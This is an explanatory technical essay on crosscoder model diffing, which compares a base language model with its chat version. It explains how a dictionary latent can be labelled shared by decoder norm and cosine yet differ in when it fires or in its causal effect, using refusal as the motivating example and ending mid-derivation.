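# When Two Models Share a Dictionary Latent but Use It Differently

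## How one dictionary is learned for two models

Model diffing compares the internals of two language models, rather than their answers, to find differences. The two are usually a base model, trained to continue text, and a chat model made by training the base model further (fine-tuning) on conversations. Refusal of harmful requests and other behaviours that matter for safety often first appear during fine-tuning, so a reviewer can save a lot of work by studying only what fine-tuning changed. One tool for this is the crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary of internal directions for both models. Researchers then sort the dictionary's entries, called latents, into those that belong to one model and those that both share.

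Suppose a dictionary learned for a base model and a chat model has a latent for harmful requests, and the latent's vector has about the same length and direction in both. By the usual test the latent is shared, so a reviewer who looks only for new latents will skip it, even though only the chat model refuses these requests.

Two findings make the example realistic. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) applied a dictionary trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to both the base and chat versions. Some existing latents had come to fire on harmful instructions in the chat version, and removing or adding a combination of their directions controlled refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that on harmful prompts the activations of base models line up with the refusal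 direction much as those of chat models do, although base models do not refuse. The paper suggests that fine-tuning connects an existing direction to a new behaviour. It studied one direction computed from activations, not dictionary latents, so its result applies to latents only by analogy. The question is whether a latent can be labelled "shared" despite a change in when it fires or in how the model uses it.

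### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a long vector of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it back. This vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the activation that dictionary methods study. These methods rest on the hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that the activation extends further along this direction when the concept is more strongly present. A model seems to have many more of these directions, called features, than its activations have dimensions, which works tolerably well as long as only a few features are present at once.

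A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions from one model. Write $\mathbf{a}(x)$ for the activation on input $x$. Each latent $j$ has an encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_j$, which sets how strongly the latent fires, and a decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_j$, which it contributes to the rebuilt activation:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_j \cdot \mathbf{a}(x) + b_j\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}.$$

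ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, so a latent is either silent or active to some positive degree. Training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

$$L = \|\mathbf{a}(x) - \hat{\mathbf{a}}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activity, which keeps most latents inactive on most inputs, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Without the factor $\|\mathbf{d}_j\|$, the length of the decoder vector, training could lower the penalty without any gain in sparsity by making every $f_j$ tiny and every decoder vector huge. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest latents. Galichin and colleagues trained theirs with 65,536 latents, of which 100 may be active on any token.

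A latent is a learned part of the dictionary, while a feature is a property of the model that the latent may capture well or badly. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction explicitly. One good reason for it is that a feature may be split over several latents. Another, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is that if two features always occur together in the training text, no method that learns from reconstruction alone can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions.

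### The crosscoder

The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic extended the SAE to several sets of activations at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, first used the method on different layers of one model and then on a model and its fine-tuned version. For two models, a researcher runs the same text through both, takes the activation of each at the same layer and token, and feeds the pair to one encoder:

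$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}} \cdot \mathbf{a}^{\text{base}}(x) + \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{a}^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\big).$$

Each latent has separate encoder weights for the two models, but the encoder adds the two products before it applies ReLU, and a single number comes out. Two decoders then use that number, one for each model $m$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{m}(x) = \mathbf{b}^{m} + \sum_j \mathbf{d}_j^{m}\,f_j(x), \qquad m = \text{base or chat}.$$

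The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of both models and charges each latent for the lengths of both its decoder vectors:

$$L = \|\mathbf{a}^{\text{base}} - \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{a}^{\text{chat}} - \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\,\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big).$$

Apart from the last bracket, this is an SAE trained on the two models' concatenated activations. An ordinary SAE would penalize each latent by the norm of its full decoder vector, $\sqrt{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. The crosscoder instead uses the sum of the two models' decoder norms, which permits exclusive latents, those with a substantial decoder vector in only one model. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) call this a key design choice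 and report that taking the norm over both models together does not produce exclusive latents.

For example, a latent might have a chat decoder vector of length 5 and a base decoder vector of length 0.5 that barely helps reconstruction. If the penalty is the sum of the two lengths, it is 5.5, and shrinking the base vector to zero lowers it by 0.5. If the penalty is the overall length, √(5² + 0.5²), it is about 5.025, and shrinking the base vector to zero lowers it by only 0.025. The sum penalizes every unit of decoder length equally, so a vector shrinks to zero if it doesn't improve reconstruction enough to offset its penalty. With the overall length, the pressure to shrink a vector weakens as the vector gets shorter, so a useless one can remain at a small length.

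*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this pressure can also force a base decoder vector to zero even though the feature is present, more weakly, in the base model. The paper detects such cases with a measurement called latent scaling. To avoid this problem, it recommends a variant, BatchTopK, which drops the penalty term. For each batch of $n$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps only the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(x)$ multiplied by the summed decoder lengths, so that on average $k$ latents are active per input. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describe versions in which the encoder averages the two models' contributions instead of adding them. This changes only a scale factor, and both decoders still use the same value of $f_j(x)$.

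The loss permits exclusive latents but does not favour them. A latent that serves both models incurs twice the sparsity penalty of one that serves a single model, but it also reduces the error in both. When the dictionary has too few latents to represent everything, training therefore tends to favour shared ones. Minder and colleagues give an example for BatchTopK: a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, is preferred to an exclusive latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. As a result, the shared class is very large. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chat transcripts. They counted roughly 225 latents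 specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model, which together make up less than two percent of the dictionary.

### Relative decoder norm and decoder cosine

Two numbers computed from the decoder vectors do the sorting. The relative decoder norm is the length of a latent's decoder vector in one model as a share of the summed lengths in both:

$$R_j^{\text{chat}} = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|}.$$

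A value near 1 marks a latent exclusive to the chat model, a value near 0 one exclusive to the base model, and 0.5 means equal lengths. The decoder cosine compares directions and ignores length:

$$\cos_j = \frac{\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \cdot \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|}.$$

It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

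A latent might have the decoder vector (3, 4) in the base model and (8, 6) in the chat model. The vectors' lengths are 5 and 10, so the relative decoder norm is 10/(5 + 10), or about 0.67. Their dot product is 24 + 24 = 48, so the cosine is 48/50 = 0.96 and the vectors are only about 16 degrees apart. Kissane and colleagues count a latent as shared when its relative norm is between 0.3 and 0.7, as it is here, and then look at the cosines of the shared latents.

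The cut-off is a convention. Lindsey and colleagues had used the same range, which they called arbitrary, to compare the residual stream before a layer component with that component's output inside one model. At 0.7, the shorter vector is only 43 percent as long as the longer one. Minder and colleagues use a different formula, which divides the difference in lengths by the longer length and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. They accept only values from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, so the shorter vector must be at least 80 percent as long as the longer one. On their scale the example scores 0.75 and counts as neither shared nor exclusive to the chat model. A general difference in scale between the models also affects the scores. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in the chat model, which shifted their whole distribution towards the chat side.

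The cosine also requires that each coordinate mean the same thing in both models, because it multiplies each coordinate of one vector by the matching coordinate of the other. There is good reason to think this holds for a base model and its chat version. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two residual streams are identical at first, and the later changes are usually modest. Galichin and colleagues supply evidence from six models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. When they moved an SAE trained on a base model from general text to chat text, the unexplained part of the activations grew by about 5 percent. Switching from the base model's activations to the chat model's added only another 2 to 3 percent. The SAE's dictionary directions are fixed, so it would not transfer this well if fine-tuning had rearranged the space.

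Unrelated models have no such common starting point. If their activations differ in dimension, the dot product is undefined. Even when the dimensions match, raw decoder cosines are not very informative, because each model arrives at its own orientation. In an idealised two-dimensional model, someone could turn every residual-stream vector by 90 degrees and adjust all the weights to match without changing the outputs. The decoder vector (8, 6) would become (−6, 8), and its cosine with (3, 4) would drop from 0.96 to 0.28. To carry directions between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken first trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. Relative decoder norms can still be computed for such a pair.

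Even where the coordinates agree, the cosine compares only the directions in which a latent writes in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues took close alignment as a sign that a latent also performs the same function in both models, but the cosine does not measure function. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) makes this point about latents from separate SAEs, where a high cosine does not test whether the two latents are active on the same tokens or whether one affects the other.

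### One activation value for both models

In a standard crosscoder, a latent has one activation value $f_j(x)$ per input, shared by both models, so it cannot fire on different tokens in the two models. Suppose that on one prompt the base model and the chat model each contribute 1 to the encoder's sum, and that on another prompt the base model contributes 0 and the chat model 2. With no bias, the latent's value is 2 both times. The latent from the example above then adds (6, 8) to the base reconstruction and (16, 12) to the chat reconstruction on both prompts. The list of active latents therefore doesn't show whether the feature was missing from the base model on the second prompt.

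Lindsey and colleagues, contrasting their method with earlier work, explain that a crosscoder treats a feature as the same when it activates on the same data points, and lets its direction vary. In model diffing, common firing is thus built into the dictionary rather than discovered. Minder and colleagues therefore list as a limitation that they cannot tell apart latents created by chat-tuning and existing latents whose activation patterns merely shifted, since the architecture offers no mechanism for doing so.

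The difference may leave some trace in the reconstruction error, since the base decoder has added something that was not in the base model's activation. But that error is already large, so the effect of one missing feature on some prompts is hard to detect. The crosscoder of Kissane and colleagues left about 22 percent of the variance unexplained in each model. Reading the two halves of the encoder's sum separately is not enough either, because training optimizes the total regardless of how the encoder divides it. If a feature nearly always occurs in both models together, an encoder that detects it from the chat activation alone will reconstruct both activations almost as well as one that uses the two equally.

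A dictionary can avoid the problem by giving each model its own activation values. *SharedSAE* (2026) does this for several models and measures how well the values agree by correlating them for each latent. The correlation includes positions where a latent is zero in one model and active in another, because excluding them would hide real disagreement. A standard crosscoder has only one series of values for each latent, so this correlation can't be computed.

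### Causal role, ablation and steering

A latent's causal role is the effect that adding or removing its contribution has later in the model or on its output. Two latents can fire on the same tokens and write the same vector but still differ in causal role if the later layers of the two models respond to that vector differently.

Ablation removes the contribution and measures the change. Let $F$ stand for everything the model does from the chosen layer onwards, ending for instance in its scores for the next token. The effect of ablating latent $j$ in an SAE is

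$$F\big(\mathbf{a}(x) - f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j\big) - F\big(\mathbf{a}(x)\big),$$

which is zero wherever the latent is silent. A related procedure, directional ablation, takes out everything that lies along a direction, whether or not a latent accounts for it. For a vector $\mathbf{r}$ of length 1 it replaces $\mathbf{a}$ by $\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{r}(\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{a})$. The two can give different results. If the activation is (5, 10) and the latent contributes (6, 8), ordinary ablation leaves (−1, 2), which still has a component of length 1 along the latent's direction, while directional ablation leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has none.

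Steering adds a chosen multiple of a direction to the model's activations, $\mathbf{a} + \alpha\mathbf{d}$, to test how its behavior changes. Because steering can be applied even to inputs where the latent would never fire by itself, it shows that the later layers respond to the direction, but not that the model ordinarily uses it. Galichin and colleagues used both kinds of intervention to study refusal. They removed a direction at every layer while the chat model responded to harmful requests, and added it at a middle layer while the model responded to harmless ones.

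The joint activation value also makes ablation with a crosscoder hard to interpret. To ablate the example latent in the base model, a researcher subtracts $f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$, which is (6, 8) when the joint value is 2. If the base model did not carry the feature on that prompt, there is nothing to remove, and the subtraction pushes the activation in the direction opposite to $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$. Any change in the output then comes from steering with a negative multiple, although the researcher has recorded it as an ablation.

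## Three measures of whether two latents are the same

Two latents can be alike in the vectors they write, the tokens on which they fire, or their effects on the model's output. Suvorikova and colleagues define a measure for each kind of likeness and prove how far one constrains another. They compare two SAEs trained at the same place in a single model, which is simpler than the crosscoder case because the model stays the same. Even then, a decoder cosine of 1 does not constrain which tokens the latents fire on, and with two models it does not determine their effects on the output either.

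### Decoder, activation and causal similarity

We compare a latent $j$ from one SAE with a latent $k$ from the other. We scale both decoder vectors to length 1 and adjust the firing values so that each contribution $f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j$ stays the same. Decoder similarity is the decoder cosine, which for vectors of length 1 is their dot product.

Activation similarity compares when and how strongly the latents fire:

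$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the tokens of some test text. Suppose the two latents fire at strengths (2, 1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 1, 0) on four tokens. The products of matching entries add up to 4, the squares in each list add up to 5, and the similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. This is the cosine between the two lists of firing values. Since no latent fires at a negative strength, the result lies between 0, when the latents never fire together, and 1, when one list is a multiple of the other.

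Unlike activation similarity, an ordinary correlation subtracts each latent's average first. This makes little difference for latents that fire rarely. If one latent fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens and another fires on the same 100 plus 300 more, all at equal strength, their activation similarity is 0.5 and their correlation is 0.49. The gap can be much larger for latents that fire on nearly every token. Two latents that fire independently of each other at constant strength, each on 90 percent of tokens, have an activation similarity of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.

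Causal similarity compares the effects of ablation. Write $\boldsymbol{\delta}_j(x)$ for the effect of ablating latent $j$ on input $x$, as defined in the previous section. Then

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\boldsymbol{\delta}_j \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\boldsymbol{\delta}_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|\boldsymbol{\delta}_k\|^2}}.$$

This is also a cosine, taken between two long lists, each made by joining the output changes on all tokens from ablating one latent. Unlike activation similarity, it can be negative. It is −1 if ablating one latent always raises the scores that ablating the other lowers, by the same amounts.

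Decoder similarity depends only on the weights of the SAEs, whereas the other two measures also depend on the test text. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs on a tiny model that writes children's stories, using the same data but different random starting values. They matched the latents of each pair of dictionaries and measured the average mismatch in firing, once on stories about animals and once on stories about family. The mismatch was 2.6 percent higher on the family stories, although the dictionaries were the same. The difference is small, and in three larger models, with ten SAEs each, its confidence intervals included zero. But two topics in ordinary prose differ much less than general web text and harmful requests do.

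### One direction with separate firing

Decoder similarity and activation similarity do not constrain each other. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 1 with two constructions that both reconstruct the activations exactly.

Two latents can have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. Suppose every activation is a positive multiple $z$ of one unit vector, and both latents have that vector as their decoder. Latent $j$ fires only when $z$ is at most 2, latent $k$ fires only when $z$ is above 2, and each fires at strength $z$. For example, if the vector is (0.6, 0.8) and four tokens have $z$ equal to 1, 2, 3 and 4, the firing values are (1, 2, 0, 0) for latent $j$ and (0, 0, 3, 4) for latent $k$. Exactly one latent fires on each token, and it reproduces the activation without error.

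For the reverse case, suppose every activation is a multiple of (1, 1), such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). One latent writes along (1, 0) and the other along the perpendicular direction (0, 1), and both fire at strengths 1, 2 and 3 on these activations. Their activation similarity is 1 and their decoder similarity is 0.

The latent that switches off above 2 is somewhat artificial, because an encoder that applies ReLU to a weighted sum cannot produce it. As $z$ grows, the firing of such a latent can rise or fall, but it cannot rise and then drop to zero. A second coordinate removes the difficulty. Let each activation be $(z, m)$, where $z$ lies between 0 and 10 and measures how strongly some concept is present, while $m$ is 0 in plain text and 10 in a conversation. Three ordinary ReLU latents then rebuild every activation exactly:

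- $\mathrm{ReLU}(z - m)$, with decoder (1, 0), fires at strength $z$ in plain text and is silent in conversations.
- $\mathrm{ReLU}(z + m - 10)$, with decoder (1, 0), is silent in plain text and fires at strength $z$ in conversations.
- $\mathrm{ReLU}(m)$, with decoder (0, 1), fires in every conversation.

A researcher who saw only the decoder vectors would take the latents that write (1, 0) for duplicates, although they never fire together.

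Trained dictionaries do split concepts in roughly this way, with larger dictionaries often containing several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recall in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three latents in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters. Suvorikova and colleagues model such a split by giving the parts the same decoder vector and letting each fire on its own share of the inputs. A part that accounts for a quarter of the original latent's total squared activation then has an activation similarity of √(1/4) = 0.5 with the original and a decoder similarity of 1.

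Likewise, a latent can have identical decoder vectors in a base model and its chat version whether the direction is present on the same tokens in both models, on some of the same tokens, or on entirely different ones.

### From firing to effects

To connect causal similarity with the other two measures, Suvorikova and colleagues approximate the effect of an ablation by a linear map. The Jacobian $J$ of the later layers is a matrix of rates: each entry gives how fast one output changes with one coordinate of the activation. For a small ablation the change in output is roughly $-f_j(x)\,J\mathbf{d}_j$, the firing strength times the response to the decoder direction. If $J$ is the same for every input, the dot product of the two effects on a token is $f_j f_k\,(J\mathbf{d}_j \cdot J\mathbf{d}_k)$, and their lengths are $f_j\|J\mathbf{d}_j\|$ and $f_k\|J\mathbf{d}_k\|$. Only the firing values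 vary from token to token, so the formula splits into two factors. This is Proposition 2:

$$s_{\text{caus}}^{\text{lin}}(j,k) = \rho(j,k)\cdot\cos\big(J\mathbf{d}_j,\,J\mathbf{d}_k\big).$$

The second factor is the cosine of the decoder vectors after the later layers transform them. It can differ greatly from the decoder cosine because $J$ may stretch some directions and flatten others. Suppose the output is a single score equal to the sum of two coordinates. The perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both raise the score by 1, so their effects have a cosine of 1 even though their decoder cosine is 0.

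Nearly parallel vectors can even have opposite effects. After scaling to length 1, the vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a decoder cosine of 0.98. If the score depends only on the second coordinate, one vector raises it and the other lowers it by the same amount, so the causal similarity is the negative of the activation similarity. This requires the later layers to be insensitive to the large component the two vectors share. Within one model, a decoder cosine of exactly 1 rules this out, because $J\mathbf{d}_j$ and $J\mathbf{d}_k$ are then the same vector, so the second factor is 1 and causal similarity equals activation similarity.

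Since a cosine never exceeds 1, activation similarity also sets an upper limit on causal similarity in this approximation. Two latents that rarely fire together therefore score low on causal similarity, even if they have the same effect when they fire.

In a real language model, the later layers are nonlinear, so $J$ varies with the input and the exact split into two factors no longer holds. A similar upper bound still holds if activation similarity gives more weight to tokens where the output responds more strongly.

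The linear approximation can fail for large ablations too. Suvorikova and colleagues illustrate this with the function $F(z) = z + Kz^3$ at $z = 0$ and a latent that fires at strength 1. The slope at zero is 1, so the approximation predicts that ablation lowers the output by 1. The true drop is $1 + K$, or 6 when $K = 5$. The approximation is much closer when only a tenth of the contribution is removed, with a predicted drop of 0.1 and a true drop of 0.105.

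### Two models with different later layers

The following extension to two models is not in Suvorikova and colleagues' paper, but the algebra is the same once each model has its own Jacobian.

Let A be a base model and B its chat version. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be a direction that a latent writes in both, and let $f_A(x)$ and $f_B(x)$ be the strengths at which the feature is present in each model on the same token. The outputs must be comparable, as they are when both models assign scores to the same vocabulary. The similarity of the two ablation effects is then

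$$s_{AB} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_A f_B]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_A^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_B^2]}}\cdot\cos\big(J_A\mathbf{d},\,J_B\mathbf{d}\big).$$

Within one model, a decoder cosine of 1 forces the second factor to be 1. Between two models, the factor can take any value from −1 to 1 even when the decoder cosine is 1, because $J_A$ and $J_B$ can turn the same $\mathbf{d}$ into quite different changes in output.

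For example, suppose the feature is present on 100 tokens in A, and in B on the same 100 tokens plus 300 more, always at strength 1. The activation similarity is 100/√(100 × 400) = 0.5. Suppose also that the output is two scores, one for starting the answer with "Sure" and one for starting it with "Sorry", and that adding $\mathbf{d}$ changes them by (1, 0) in A and by (0.6, 0.8) in B. Both changes have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so their cosine is 0.6. The similarity of the ablation effects is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The decoder cosine is still 1, and the relative decoder norm is 0.5 if the latent's decoder vectors are equally long in the two models, so the latent would count as perfectly shared by both of the usual criteria.

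A researcher who has only the product cannot tell which factor is low. A product of 0.3 could come from identical firing with a response cosine of 0.3, or from identical responses with an activation similarity of 0.3. Researchers therefore need to measure the two factors separately. They must also take the firing strengths from each model individually, not from the crosscoder's joint value.

A cosine also does not depend on size. Suppose the feature fires on the same tokens at strength 1 in both models, and adding $\mathbf{d}$ raises the "Sorry" score by 1 in A and by 10 in B. The decoder, activation and causal similarities are all 1. Yet if "Sure" would otherwise score 3 points higher than "Sorry", the feature leaves A's answer unchanged and turns B's into a refusal. A comparison of effects should therefore include the ratio of their sizes, which here is 10. The relative decoder norm cannot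 replace this ratio because it does not measure how strongly the later layers respond.

In the extreme case, the direction has no effect in one of the models, so $J_A\mathbf{d}$ is zero and the cosine is undefined. This is why Suvorikova and colleagues restrict their definition to latents with some effect. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues studied may come close to this case, since it is active in base models on harmful prompts, yet they don't refuse. Only comparing the sizes of the effects would detect such a change.

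Averaging over text can also hide a change, because a model's response to a direction depends on the input. Suppose a feature fires at strength 1 on the same 100 tokens in both models. On 90 tokens from ordinary text, ablating the feature changes both models' outputs by the same vector of length 1. On the other 10, from harmful requests, the two changes also have length 1 but are perpendicular to each other. The causal similarity is 90/100 = 0.9 overall but 0 on the harmful requests. Anyone looking for safety-relevant changes would have to compute the similarity separately on those inputs.

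### What decoder cosine predicts within one model

The constructions prove that disagreement is possible, but not that it is common. In practice, decoder cosine predicts firing fairly well when both latents belong to the same model.

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model. They compared decoder cosine similarity with activation similarity for latents from the two smallest SAEs, which have 768 and 1,536 latents. For pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, they report that decoder cosine accounts for 87 percent of the variance in activation similarity (R² = 0.87). The latents in one pair with a cosine of 0.99 fired strongly on the same inputs and raised the scores of similar next tokens. Leask and colleagues used decoder cosine to match latents because it takes less compute and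 captures a latent's effect on the reconstruction.

Leask and colleagues also tested whether decoder cosine predicts which latents can replace one another. When they added single latents from a 1,536-latent SAE to a 768-latent one, those whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine below 0.7 tended to lower the reconstruction error, which suggests that the smaller SAE lacked the information they carried. Latents with a closer match tended to raise the error, because the combined dictionary represented the same content twice. Swapping groups of similar latents between the two SAEs avoided this duplication and, on average, lowered the error. They used a cut-off of 0.7 for GPT-2 small but 0.4 for two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

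Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compared latents by their explanations. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and paired the latents of two training runs by their decoder vectors. An automated pipeline wrote a short explanation of each latent, and a language model then rated the similarity in meaning of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10.

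| Decoder cosine of the pair | Number of pairs | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The ratings rise steadily with the cosine, and about 83 percent of the pairs fall in the top band. However, each average is based on only 20 pairs, and the top band is too wide to tell whether a cosine of 0.95 is better than one of 0.65.

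*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) adds some evidence from SAEs trained on different text. It matched latents from SAEs trained on medical questions to latents from Google's general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, all for Gemma 2 models. It did this once by decoder vector and once by encoder vector, which determines when a latent fires. Most latents with a close decoder match also had a close encoder match. A smaller group matched one latent by decoder and a different one by encoder.

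All of these comparisons involve two dictionaries for one model, so both dictionaries receive the same activation on every token, and the layers that follow are identical. If two latents write the same vector at the same strength on the same token, ablating either one has the same effect. Neither Leask and colleagues nor Song and colleagues could therefore have observed a change in causal role, or a feature appearing on new tokens after fine-tuning. Their results justify using decoder cosine to match latents across dictionaries, which is a different task from deciding whether one crosscoder latent behaves the same way in two models.

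Most shared latents probably do behave alike in a base model and its chat version, since fine-tuning usually changes the activations only modestly. But even a small share of exceptions may matter for a safety review. If just one percent of the non-exclusive latents in Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder had changed in firing or causal role, that would be about 160 latents, nearly as many as are specific to the chat model.

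The evidence is also weakest for latents that fire rarely. In Song and colleagues' experiment, matched latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones. Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared firing across SAEs for three small models. The latents that fired most weakly, which together supplied a tenth of the total squared firing, accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the mismatch between dictionaries. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary text, so latents for them could easily be among the poorly matched ones.

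### Decoder cosine and ablation between layers

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* compares decoder cosine with causal effects more directly, though it studies transitions between neighbouring layers of a single model rather than differences between models. The main experiment used three SAEs on Pythia-160M: one for the residual stream after layer 7, one for the residual stream after layer 8, and one for the update that layer 8's MLP adds in between. (An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token's activation separately.) The researchers looked for triples in which a latent in the earlier residual stream and a latent in the update together predict a target latent in the later residual stream.

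They then ran the model again and removed the update latent's contribution on tokens where both it and the earlier latent were active. They counted an effect as strong if the target latent's average firing on those tokens changed by at least two of its standard deviations. Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 (14.5 percent) had a strong effect.

A high decoder cosine was a good predictor of a strong effect. Of the 3,211 triples in which the update and target latents had a cosine of at least 0.7, 2,254 (70.2 percent) had a strong effect, nearly five times the overall rate. This makes geometric sense because a latent that writes in the target's direction adds directly to what the target latent represents. The other 957 triples fell short of the threshold for a strong effect despite the close alignment.

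A low cosine, however, did not rule out an effect. In 88.0 percent of the triples with strong effects, both the earlier latent and the update latent had a cosine below 0.7 with the target, and in 62.1 percent both cosines were below 0.4. Two poorly aligned latents can have a strong effect together. Suppose, for example, that the target latent fires only when the activation extends more than 5 units along its direction. The earlier latent contributes 3 units, and the update latent writes a vector of length 10 at a cosine of 0.3, which contributes another 3. The total of 6 is enough for the target to fire, which it would not do without the update.

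The pattern was weaker in Gemma 3 4B, a larger model from Google. The researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples, using existing SAEs for layers 21 and 22. They found 12,139 strong effects, of which 53.6 percent had both cosines below 0.7 and 18.9 percent had both below 0.4. These percentages may not hold for the full set of triples. It is also unclear how much the Pythia result depends on the model, the layers and the SAEs.

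The experiment measured the response of latents one layer later, not the final output, and it did not compare a model with its fine-tuned version. Its result still suggests how a shared latent's causal role could change while its decoder vector stays fixed. If a latent's effect depends on which other latents are active with it, fine-tuning can change that effect by making one of those other latents fire on new inputs.

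## Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Lindsey and colleagues first inferred a common function from aligned decoder vectors in October 2024, when they compared Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic, with its base model. They wanted to review models the way programmers review software, by checking only what has changed since the last version. They described the work as preliminary and asked readers to treat it like results shown at a lab meeting. Their paper discusses the shared latents in only one paragraph, but other researchers have since repeated that paragraph's conclusion.

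### One million latents in three clusters

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the residual stream at the middle layer of both models. When they plotted the relative decoder norms, the latents fell into three clusters, one exclusive to each model and one shared. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, so about 99 percent of the dictionary was shared.

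Lindsey and colleagues mostly discuss the exclusive latents. Some of the base model's exclusive latents represented human-assistant conversations that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But they chose their examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

For the shared latents, the researchers checked whether the two decoder vectors pointed in the same direction. Almost all pairs were highly aligned, which they took as a sign that these latents stand for the same concept in both models and "perform the same function". But for a few thousand latents, the alignment was very low or negative. They suspected that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts from the base model in a new way, but did not investigate this in depth. These latents are about as numerous as the exclusive latents in either model, so they could account for a good part of what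 fine-tuning changed.

### From direction to function

Spelled out, the inference runs as follows:

1. A latent's two decoder vectors have similar lengths, so the latent helps to rebuild the activations of both models.
2. The two vectors point the same way, so the latent contributes the same direction to both reconstructions.
3. The direction therefore represents the same concept in both models.
4. The concept therefore has the same function in both models.

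Lindsey and colleagues measured the lengths and directions of the decoder vectors. They did not measure when the feature was present in each model separately, which the claim about the concept depends on, or how the latent affected each model's output, which the claim about function describes. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that even two latents in the same model can have the same decoder direction and never activate together.

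The decoder lengths do carry some information about firing, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 on a certain set of tokens. The chat model's activations contain the vector $\mathbf{v}$ on all of these tokens, but the base model's contain it only on a share $p$ of them. If no other latent makes up the difference, the chat decoder vector that minimises the squared error is $\mathbf{v}$, and the base decoder vector is the average, $p\mathbf{v}$. The relative decoder norm is then

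$$R^{\text{chat}} = \frac{\|\mathbf{v}\|}{p\,\|\mathbf{v}\| + \|\mathbf{v}\|} = \frac{1}{1+p}.$$

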